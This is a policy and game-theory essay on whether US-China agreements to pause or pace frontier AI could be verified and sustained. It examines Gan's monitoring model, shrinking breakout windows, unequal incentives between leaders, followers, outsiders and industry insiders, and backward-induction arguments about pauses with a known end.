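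If the parties never increased the monitoring, the agreement would fail sooner. If they kept it at 0.0319, which is just enough on the first day, the same formula gives an average payoff from cheating that rises from 2.5 to about 2.67 at month 12 and 2.83 at month 24, while the payoff from complying stays at 2.5. The reward for a breakout doesn't change over this period, so cheating becomes more tempting only because the rival has less time to notice it.

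Monitoring that meets Gan's test makes compliance an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too, so the prisoner's dilemma in effect becomes an assurance game. Such monitoring is also weak protection against a government that cheats anyway. At the minimum intensity that meets the test, a breakout succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they would be willing to, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. These odds would do little to reassure a country that feared its rival might be reckless or might value a breakout more highly than the formula assumes.

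### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions to see how far the last workable date moves:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth signing |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
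| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower's own research supplies 59% of its initial progress, not 19% | 2.5 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The game ends at month 31.8 because, after that, a secret programme could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The pause is due to end at month 36.

Delay in restarting development shortens the period in which the agreement is workable. A government that needed two months to decide how to respond would lose eight months of that period. Uneven prospects in a race also shorten it, because the side that is behind has a smaller share of what cooperation protects and so finds a breakout more attractive.

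A pause is hardest to start and maintain when the rivals are similar. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it closes the gap. If it has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much. When the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the defector ahead at once, so the agreement's success depends on how large a lead is decisive. The agreement works until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never works if six months' worth is enough. A pause among the leading American companies, which are close rivals, might resemble these cases more than the main example.

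The leader can also cheat. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, even though the leader's computing power is growing. If that window instead shrinks as computing power grows, it becomes shorter than the leader's window to respond to the follower, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Governments could lengthen the catch-up time. Better protection of the leader's algorithms might halve the rate of diffusion, which would raise the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 to 14.9 months. Restricting the follower's chips might slow its own research by a quarter, which would raise the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. However, a follower that has just signed an agreement may see tighter chip controls as unfriendly.

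Matched safety research is a more cooperative option. In the main simulation, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, a mutual pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, but a breakout doesn't become safer, because the requirement ends once someone defects. In the simulation, matching lowers the probability of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a 32% cut. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk, lowering it to 6.8%. The payoff from complying then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement works until month 25.5.

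That step is a generous assumption, because a fall from 2.3% to 1.6% is 0.7 percentage points, whereas a fall from 10% to 6.8% is 3.2. Each point of reduction adds about two months to the agreement, so if only the 0.7 carried over, matched research would still help, but it would add about a month and a half instead of six and a half.

### When the threat to restart is empty

Deterrence also requires that a country that catches its rival wants to restart. In the example, restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. Under Gan's general condition, a country prefers to restart when the strategic control it would recover, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else it values. In the example, the first quantity is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the second is 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8.

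These numbers are based on the assumption that the parties would probably survive a race. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and a 36-month mutual pause only 2.3% of the time. At 80%, restarting would recover only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost alone, so a leader that discovered a breakout would prefer to keep waiting. The follower can work this out in advance, and no amount of monitoring will deter it, because it loses nothing if the leader finds out.

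Game theorists call this kind of game chicken: each side would rather give way than collide, so whichever commits first to going ahead wins.

Safety research continues during the pause and gradually makes a race more survivable. Under the simulation's own risks, the agreement becomes workable only after 6.1 months, because the leader would then restart if it had to. But the same research reduces what the parties gain by avoiding a race, and the response window keeps shrinking. At month 10.4 the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring.

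The agreement still breaks down when AI development is less dangerous. When Gan assumes that full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk. The threat to restart is then believable from the first day, but the countries have less reason to pay for monitoring, and the agreement lasts until month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 5.3.

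In the models of the previous section, more danger generally made restraint easier to sustain. In this game, too much danger can undermine restraint, because the only available punishment is racing, which would also hurt the punisher. A party too frightened to race might still impose sanctions, but the game doesn't include them.

### How literally to take month 18.9

This date is too unreliable to plan a treaty around. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. Small changes in the inputs can greatly change the result. If a successful breakout were valued at 4 instead of 3.2, the formula would require a critical window of more than 12 months, and the agreement would fail on the first day.

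The simulation's inputs are not much firmer. They come largely from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk "for the sake of example" and roughly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The length of the takeoff matters little, though. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the last workable date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

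Gan's game also treats each review date in isolation, so the countries decide whether to comply as if they could not reward or punish each other later. Adding the threat of lost future cooperation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, could make the agreement last longer. But the game also leaves out false alarms, which could start a race that neither side wanted.

A more serious problem is Gan's assumption that a breakout succeeds, and wins the follower a decisive advantage, once the follower overtakes the frozen leader. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader doesn't notice and waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's level after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts after the pause and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If winning means finishing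 first, this breakout fails, so the follower has no temptation to try it. The game applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for cyberattacks before the leader recovered.

Real windows might also be longer because a real defector might have only the chips that inspectors had missed, whereas Gan's follower runs its whole normal research programme in secret. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips. With the remaining 1.5% of its computing power, the follower's own research would run at about an eighth of its usual speed, and the simplified formula above would give a catch-up time more than twice as long. If the parties tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would not grow, so the window for this kind of cheating would hardly shrink. It would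 still shrink for a country that misused its declared data centres, or threw out the inspectors and took over the centres.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. If a defector's available computing power grows during the pause and nothing offsets that growth, the other participants have less and less time to respond, whatever payoffs one assumes.

### Stored-up progress

Gan's simulation also shows how much the accumulated computing power would speed up development after a pause. The leader takes 18 months to reach the final milestone if it never pauses. After a 12-month pause it needs 11.2 months, after 24 months it needs 6.5, and after 36 months only 3.6. The 36-month pause therefore postpones the final milestone by less than 22 months.

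Gan nevertheless finds that longer pauses are much safer. The probability of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month mutual pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. These results depend on the assumptions that a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability, and that whichever country finishes first can also end the danger from its rival's programme. If the follower instead finishes its programme independently, the risk is 79% with a 24-month pause and 99% in a race.

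The simulation also assumes that a given rise in capability carries the same risk however fast it happens, and that a dangerous model adds risk for each month it is in use. Apart from leaving less time for safety research, a faster takeoff after the pause is therefore no more dangerous in the simulation than a slow one, and may even be safer.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, treats the speed of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as the main danger if the deal collapses. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the pause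 if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks in the first case and a day in the second.

Algorithms would accumulate too. Plan A lets companies research new methods as long as they publish them, and the parties then decide which are too dangerous to use. A defector could start using all the banned methods almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and know-how over the 2030s, so each party would have more rivals to watch.

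Forethought concludes that the pause itself would become unstable. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, a party that suspected one would be tempted to start its own first. It would be cheating because it expected its rival to cheat, perhaps wrongly, whereas a country in Gan's game cheats because it expects its rival to keep complying.

The harm a pause does by speeding up an intelligence explosion depends on how dangerous AI would be without the pause. If an explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But if limited computing power would have prevented one and the risk was only 10%, the pause could create a new danger. Plan A's provision for destroying data centres is meant to prevent this.

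Forethought leans towards the opposite design, in which the parties stop building chips and data centres and let capability rise slowly through better software. A defector would then have less to exploit. But large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than small, clever ones that don't, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. The essay's best argument is that parties that limit hardware first could build more later if they needed to, but would find it very hard to destroy expensive data centres once they had built them. In terms of Gan's model, a freeze on hardware would remove the growth in computing power that shrinks the window, though better software would then start to shrink it.

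### Forces outside the model

In Gan's model, only computing power improves a defector's prospects over time. Better algorithms would improve them too, and a ban on research might not stop all algorithmic progress. The September 2026 essay *AI breakout time* proposed capping AI capability based on how long a skilled, well-funded defector would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay suggests two to three years, so that about one year would remain even if the estimate were badly wrong.

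Under this approach the parties would adjust the cap as conditions changed. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, they might have to destroy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of the most capable permitted model and fall back on its predecessor. They could also reduce the number of chips any party may hold. This addresses Gan's problem, since a cap that falls as computing power grows can keep the window constant, but the parties would have to give up more each year to comply. The essay's author thinks AI that can fully improve itself is only one or two years away, so even the opening cap would require destroying some of today's best models, and the companies that own them would object.

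A breakthrough that needs very little computing power would be more alarming, since inspectors might never find the project behind it. An exchange in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that such discoveries have historically been rare and that nothing in Plan A would make them more likely. This is somewhat reassuring for a pause of a year or two, but less so for one that lasts decades. Plan A's designers say in *Additional research for Plan A* that they remain substantially uncertain about secret projects.

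Successful safety research might weaken an agreement. Once researchers know how to control AI somewhat more capable than the agreement allows, keeping the limit where it is protects against less, and the parties have a good reason to raise it. They can do so together if they agree, but if they don't, one of them may break an agreement that it sincerely believes is no longer needed. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear which conditions should determine when the parties relax the limits.

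Fear may also fade without any progress on safety. A deal that followed an incident like July's attack on Hugging Face would rest on estimates of danger that governments made while they were alarmed. If the pause worked and nothing terrible happened for two years, those estimates would probably fall, and the people making them would change. Forethought makes the same point about Plan A, noting that presidents change and popular support for a pause may wane. No one in this debate has measured how quickly that would happen, but by Gan's formulas, a modest loss of alarm can do more damage to an agreement than a year of growth in computing power can. Suppose governments came to believe that all three risks in the game were a quarter lower, so that a race carried a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%. The critical window would rise from 6.89 months to about 11, and the agreement would stop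 being worth keeping around month 3.

Cheaper verification might well offset the growing temptation to defect. The critical window is proportional to the cost of monitoring. In the main example, that cost would have to fall by about 17% to keep the agreement worthwhile at month 24, and by roughly a third at month 30. Astral Codex Ten describes the equipment for monitoring data centres as one to two years from ready, so large savings in its first few years of use are quite possible.

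Monitoring may also cost less from the start than Gan assumes. In Gan's main example, it uses up more than half of each country's gain from the pause, even on the first day. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate for Plan A of single-digit billions of dollars at first, and then 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. For governments that think a catastrophe is at stake, this is a trivial sum. But inspections can also reveal military and commercial secrets. Neither figure includes this risk, and a government might refuse even cheap inspections because of it.

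AI could make cheating easier too. Forethought worries that a defector could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. It suggests that all AI models should refuse to help with this, though the people trying to strengthen the inspections would need AI to look for the same weaknesses.

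## How do the interests of leaders, followers, outsiders and insiders differ?

Gan's game gives both governments the same payoffs. Real governments would enter a slowdown from unequal positions, so one may object to terms that suit the other. If capability freezes where it is, the leader keeps its lead without spending heavily to defend it. The follower gets time to build chips and power stations, and can stop worrying that the leader will get too far ahead to catch, but it must stay behind while the freeze lasts. If the agreement instead lets the follower rise to the leader's level, as Plan A does, the leader gives up its lead.

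Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A fails because American and Chinese interests conflict. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but Washington is very unlikely to grant them. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept permanent second place, and wants the US to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

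Whether any slowdown terms suit both the leader and the follower depends on how bad a race would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 and that a catastrophe would destroy them all. A slowdown carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so it is worth an expected 90. A race carries a higher risk, and the follower expects to win 35% of whatever benefits remain. The table shows which divisions of the benefits each side would prefer to a race.

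| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Share of a race the leader expects to win | Smallest share the leader would accept in a deal | Largest share the follower would let the leader have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 51% | 73% |
| 30% | 80% | 62% | 73% |
| 12% | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| 12% | 80% | 78% | 66% |

In the last row no deal is possible, because the two sides don't fear the race much and disagree about who would win it. Friedman points out that verification can't help in such a case, because one side would never sign the terms that inspectors would check. Friedman is also right that a common danger does not resolve disagreements over relative power, but a greater danger leaves more room for resolving them, as the first two rows show.

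### How far behind is China?

The size of the American lead determines how much the US has to lose. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated in late 2026 that China was six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation (training a model on another model's answers), buying training data for less a few months after the leaders bought it, reading about promising methods, and theft.

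The first figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch compared when companies released their models and found an average lag of about seven months. The second comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months.

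ChinaTalk would add two months to the measured lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The estimate for distillation is less certain, because there is little evidence to calibrate it. In one experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that copying works well, but it is hard to convert that result into a number of months for a whole country. The conversion from hardware to time is also imprecise. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the value of only a tenfold advantage at one to two years.

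Other measurements of the current gap are close to ChinaTalk's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the American and British governments jointly judged the Chinese model Kimi K3 to be about six months behind in cyber capabilities. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from between six and ten months for most of 2025.

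The gap may have started to widen again since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that it could reach nine months, as the US restricts renting chips abroad and American companies make distillation harder. China has a lot to lose from these measures. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power from rented access to foreign data centres and another fifth from smuggled chips.

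All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is effectively the time needed to catch up. The two can differ a lot. In Gan's main example, a six-month lag takes a year to close.

ChinaTalk concludes that the US could slow down alone more safely than most people think. Limiting American companies' computing power or methods would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might not shrink it at all, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. Some people in China also seem to think copying has limits. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models,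 partly because he thought copying Claude would make it hard to ever surpass it.

This is reassuring for a slowdown of a few months. But in a pause of several years, Chinese companies would have time to reach the American level through their own research, and nothing would then stop them from passing it.

It is also unclear how large a lead the US would need to feel comfortable slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and got no clear answer. In practice they seemed to want as large a lead as possible. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A government that thinks every month counts won't be ready to slow down with a lead of nine months or even 14.

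### Would a ceiling waste China's advantages?

The Brussels Times argues that China has good reasons to refuse a ceiling, because a freeze would hold it in second place just as its advantages were becoming clear. Chinese models have been closing in on American ones, and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. American data centres also face growing local opposition, which blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7% in April and ranked China ahead in energy infrastructure.

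Qian thinks the energy argument is weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Chinese AI is limited by the supply of advanced chips and memory, so a slowdown would not turn spare electricity into computing power.

That argument is convincing for a slowdown of a year or two but less so for a longer one. Astral Codex Ten says that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, about as long as Plan A would delay superintelligence. By the end, China could have both the chips and the power to run them. A pause that stops capability work but lets construction continue should therefore suit China well, because it would restart from a stronger position. The ceiling wastes China's advantages only if it is permanent or also covers hardware.

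A cap on the most capable models might also hurt China less, since the country has other aims. Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers concentrate on making models efficient, getting people to use them and building them into physical machines. Most of that could continue under a cap. An American official who believed this might think that the deal would have the US give up the one contest it was winning.

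### Why a stronger future rival cannot bind itself

Even when both sides would prefer some deal to a race, an expected shift in power can prevent one. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why in the case of states that fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. A state that expects to weaken would accept a settlement if it could be sure of keeping its share. But its rival can't credibly promise not to demand better terms once it is stronger, so the weakening state may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

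In the first row of the table, the leader can expect 65% of a race worth 70, or 45.5. The follower offers a slowdown in which it will catch up, and promises that the leader will still get 50 of the 90 afterwards. Both would gain, since the leader would get 50 instead of 45.5 and the follower 40 instead of 24.5. But once the two are level, the leader could expect only half the value of a race, or 35. The follower could then threaten to race unless the leader settled for little more than 35. The leader foresees this and races now, unless the follower can give it something worth at least 10.5 in advance.

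A slower shift is easier to compensate for. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 60%, a race would still be worth 42 to it, and an advance of 3.5 would be enough. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the parties can compensate for in the meantime.

The United States is the weakening party if electricity and chips will eventually favour China, or if the agreement lets China catch up. It could act early without going to war, either by refusing to slow down or by using its present lead to build a larger one. Amodei's China policy looks like an attempt to build a larger lead. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting chip controls and related measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, "the window when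 AI becomes geopolitically most important".

Over those same years, China could be the country losing power. If American AI starts to improve itself and the chip controls work, the US might gain a decisive lead, and China would have little reason to trust an American promise not to use it. China has some leverage now. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that the US depends on Chinese rare earths for weapons and on Chinese components for data centres. If China's government expected this leverage to shrink, it would have a reason to use it soon or to devote all its resources to catching up. Both countries could therefore be right to fear decline, China over the next few years and the US over the next ten or twenty.

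In Powell's terms, a slowdown that keeps relative positions steady makes acting early less attractive, while one designed to let the follower catch up has to do so gradually and give the leader something in return along the way. Friedman's alternative to Plan A is roughly of this gradual kind and would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

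Plan A tries to make up for the missing promise by using data centres as hostages. Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the deal collapsed. Friedman objects that such valuable, exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike or seize them first during a false alarm. The objection is serious, because the threat of losing a data centre only discourages its owner from breaking the deal if the owner expects to keep it by complying.

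### Countries outside the agreement

Most countries have no frontier AI company and would give up little by joining a slowdown agreement. According to The Brussels Times, the president of the European Commission endorsed pacing in September 2026, although Europe had no part in the talks between Trump and Xi. The outsiders that could threaten an agreement are those willing to host or supply a rival project.

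In defending its treaty, MIRI has examined the threat from countries that stay outside it. An outsider might try to build superintelligence itself, or let companies from member countries move their research there. Its AI companies could also undercut competitors that bear the costs of compliance, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments against joining. Early on, a few members would have to pay to monitor many outsiders.

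MIRI answers that an outsider without chips can do little. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory. A coalition of the US, China and their close allies could cut off everyone else's supply, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete.

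Members would get access to shared computing clusters, while outsiders would face sanctions and bans on selling AI services to members. It would be illegal for members' citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and the coalition would fund safer jobs for former AI developers. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters.

Such a coalition could plausibly hold without universal membership if China belongs to it. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country with large stocks of chips and a growing chip industry. China's success at smuggling and renting chips shows how badly controls can leak when a rich country wants to evade them, although a small country acting against both the US and China would find evasion much harder.

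Even a coalition that doesn't need everyone to join depends heavily on a few suppliers. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. If ASML's machines are indispensable, the Dutch government can demand major concessions for joining, and can demand more later by threatening to leave.

Chip controls work less well against entrants that need less hardware. Epoch AI describes how ideas spread from rich laboratories to poorer ones through gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. If the leaders stopped advancing, such teams would have a fixed target to catch up to. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel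 the coalition's hardware advantage, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years.

### Staff, investors and incumbents

Some employees of AI companies would also lose from a slowdown. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay from before 2025, argues that the researchers who raise capability tend to have the most status in their companies and know the most valuable secrets. If a pause left them idle, they could take those secrets to a rival that was still working. A company that expected this would be reluctant to pause. A threat to leave can be powerful. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used one to force the board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive.

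A coordinated slowdown weakens this threat, because the main rivals would have stopped too. Staff could still leave for start-ups below the agreement's thresholds or for countries outside it. The essay suggests warning staff early and offering them paid leave, for several years if necessary. Its commenters add that each employee could have a "pause role" ready, and that companies should pay more in cash and less in shares, since shares would lose value when capability work stopped. Many employees might accept limits anyway, as July's employee statement on pacing suggests, though signing it was a smaller sacrifice than losing share value would be.

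Investors have put in money expecting AI progress to continue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The largest data-centre companies have issued more than $350 billion in bonds this year, according to The Brussels Times, and they have to pay the interest whether or not AI improves. During a pause, a company could keep selling its current model and would save the cost of training the next one. A short pause might therefore not hurt investors much, but a long one would undermine the forecasts they relied on when they invested.

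The pressure would be greatest on companies with little other income. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could wait out a pause, but Mint reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. An analyst at the financial-services firm Morningstar called stalling "an existential risk" for them. Based on figures from 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A pause of the same length would therefore not hurt all companies equally, and Beijing might have to subsidise its smaller ones to keep them from cheating or collapsing.

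Leading companies might profit from limits. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A cap on new models protects whoever already has the best ones, and a large company can more easily afford audits and embedded evaluators than a start-up can. The Brussels Times sees a commercial pattern in the responses to Amodei. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call, while those of Meta and Nvidia, which sells AI chips, resisted it.

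An agreement may last longer if some companies profit from its limits, since those companies have a reason to keep the limits even if they don't care about safety. But they will also want to keep limits that are no longer useful, and the companies that the limits shut out will lobby to abolish them.

### Changes of government

A government can't easily bind its successors. Friedman notes that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president could reach a deal faster without the Senate, but the next president could drop it more easily. Opposition is already strong. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China.

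The Chinese Communist Party can direct companies and resources quickly and does not face elections, but Friedman doubts that it could accept independent audits, disclose military-linked work truthfully or credibly limit its own discretion. The US might therefore sign an agreement and later withdraw, while China might stay in without convincing anyone that it was complying. Friedman notes that Plan A itself gives about a 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

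### The case against pacing

Some critics of pacing agree that AI is moving too fast but still think an agreement would make things worse. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records one such argument, made in August 2026 by antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs. A nuclear weapon is useful mainly as a threat, so its owner has to reveal it, whereas AI can write code, analyse markets or plan a political campaign in secret. A party that cheated would therefore benefit from the first day, long before it achieved a breakout.

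Regulation would also attract people with other aims, antra argues. Businesses threatened by AI would support limits to protect themselves, and skilled lobbyists would reshape those limits. Politics would then make it almost impossible to end the pause, even after researchers had done the safety work it was meant for. Parties that could foresee this would have less reason to comply. Meanwhile, computing power would move to the black market, where nobody could supervise it. Supporters of a pause would need to solve all of these problems, because any one of them could make it fail.

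*Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds an objection to Amodei's version of a slowdown, which asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader may pause while the follower races. The article argues that such a race ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Chip controls can limit China's capabilities without giving it a reason to slow down.

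The point about secret use is a good one, and the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh leave it out. But its strength depends on what the agreement allows. If everyone can keep using existing AI models, a cheater gains only the advantage that its secretly built models have over those. The argument is much stronger against a treaty like MIRI's, whose limits would tighten as algorithms improved, than against pacing, under which the permitted models would keep getting better.

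antra doubts that any regulation of training could last more than three or four years without defection, but gives no calculation for this. Even if the guess is right, it leaves enough time for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Part of the disagreement is also about values. antra sees some good in futures where humans have lost power but other minds flourish, and so has less to fear from going ahead than most governments would.

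## Does a foreseeable end undermine the agreement from the start?

Suppose two countries agree to a twelve-month pause, and both know the day it ends. Each month, each country either holds back or races. In this example, with invented numbers, each country gets 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the year, each country would get 36 if both always held back but only 12 if both always raced, so the threat of a race seems like it should keep both holding back.

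Backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back from it, leads to the opposite conclusion. Neither country can be punished after month twelve, so both race in that month. In month eleven, both know they will race in month twelve whatever happens, so they gain nothing from restraint and race then too. The same reasoning applies to month ten, and so on back to the first month. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that this holds for any finite number of rounds, and calls the result "disturbing" because people in experiments do cooperate, at least for a while.

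The problem matters because many proposed slowdowns have a foreseeable end. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, and Plan A's pause would run from 2035 to 2040.

### The chance of continuing

Backward induction needs a known last month, so it can't be applied if nobody knows which month will be the last. Let *p* be the chance, each month, that the arrangement continues for another month. Both countries promise to hold back, and to race permanently if either breaks the promise. A country that keeps the promise expects a total of 3/(1 − *p*). A country that breaks it gets 5 now and 1 in every later month, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. This condition is easy to meet, since an arrangement with a one-half chance of continuing lasts only two months on average.

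This assumes that a defector faces its rival's response. If a breakout instead ends the contest and gives the winner a prize worth 20, holding back is better only if 3/(1 − *p*) is at least 20, which requires *p* to be at least 0.85. The parties must then expect the arrangement to last nearly seven months on average. For a prize of 100, they must expect about 33 months.

Breakouts can also fail. Suppose a failed attempt earns the defector 1 that month and starts a permanent race:

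| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Least chance of continuing that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.55 |
| 10% | None needed |

In the last row, an attempt is a bad bet even in a month that both countries know to be the last.

### The argument that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the most ambitious use of this reasoning against a pause. It takes the risk of extinction seriously, but argues that no self-preserving government could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. According to the essay, a pause would lack all four of the things it needs: a game with no known end, verifiable compliance, a rational case for restraint, and a kind of uncertainty that favours caution.

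The author begins with the folk theorem, a family of results showing that players who care enough about their future dealings can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. The author says deterrence worked in the Cold War because everyone understood that the game would not end. Superintelligence could end it, because beyond some level of capability an advantage would reinforce itself until the trailing parties gave up. Unlike a game that stops at random, this one could end because a party chose to cross that level, which is why the required chance of continuing rose from 0.5 to 0.85 above. The parties might still meet this higher requirement.

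The essay also claims that cooperation needs a positive chance that the game goes on forever, which is wrong. If the chance of continuing is 0.9 every month, the game is certain to end eventually, yet restraint still passes the 0.85 test. The temptation to defect matters as well as the length of the game. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which the chance of continuing falls over time towards one half. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the other gets −3. When the lone defector gets 5, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round, although no round is ever known to be the last. When the lone defector gets 4, cooperation can last if the chance of continuing falls slowly enough.

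*Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) identifies games in which players can improve on the one-shot result even as the chance of continuing falls towards zero. The two-choice game above is not one of them, because both countries would race once that chance fell permanently below one half.

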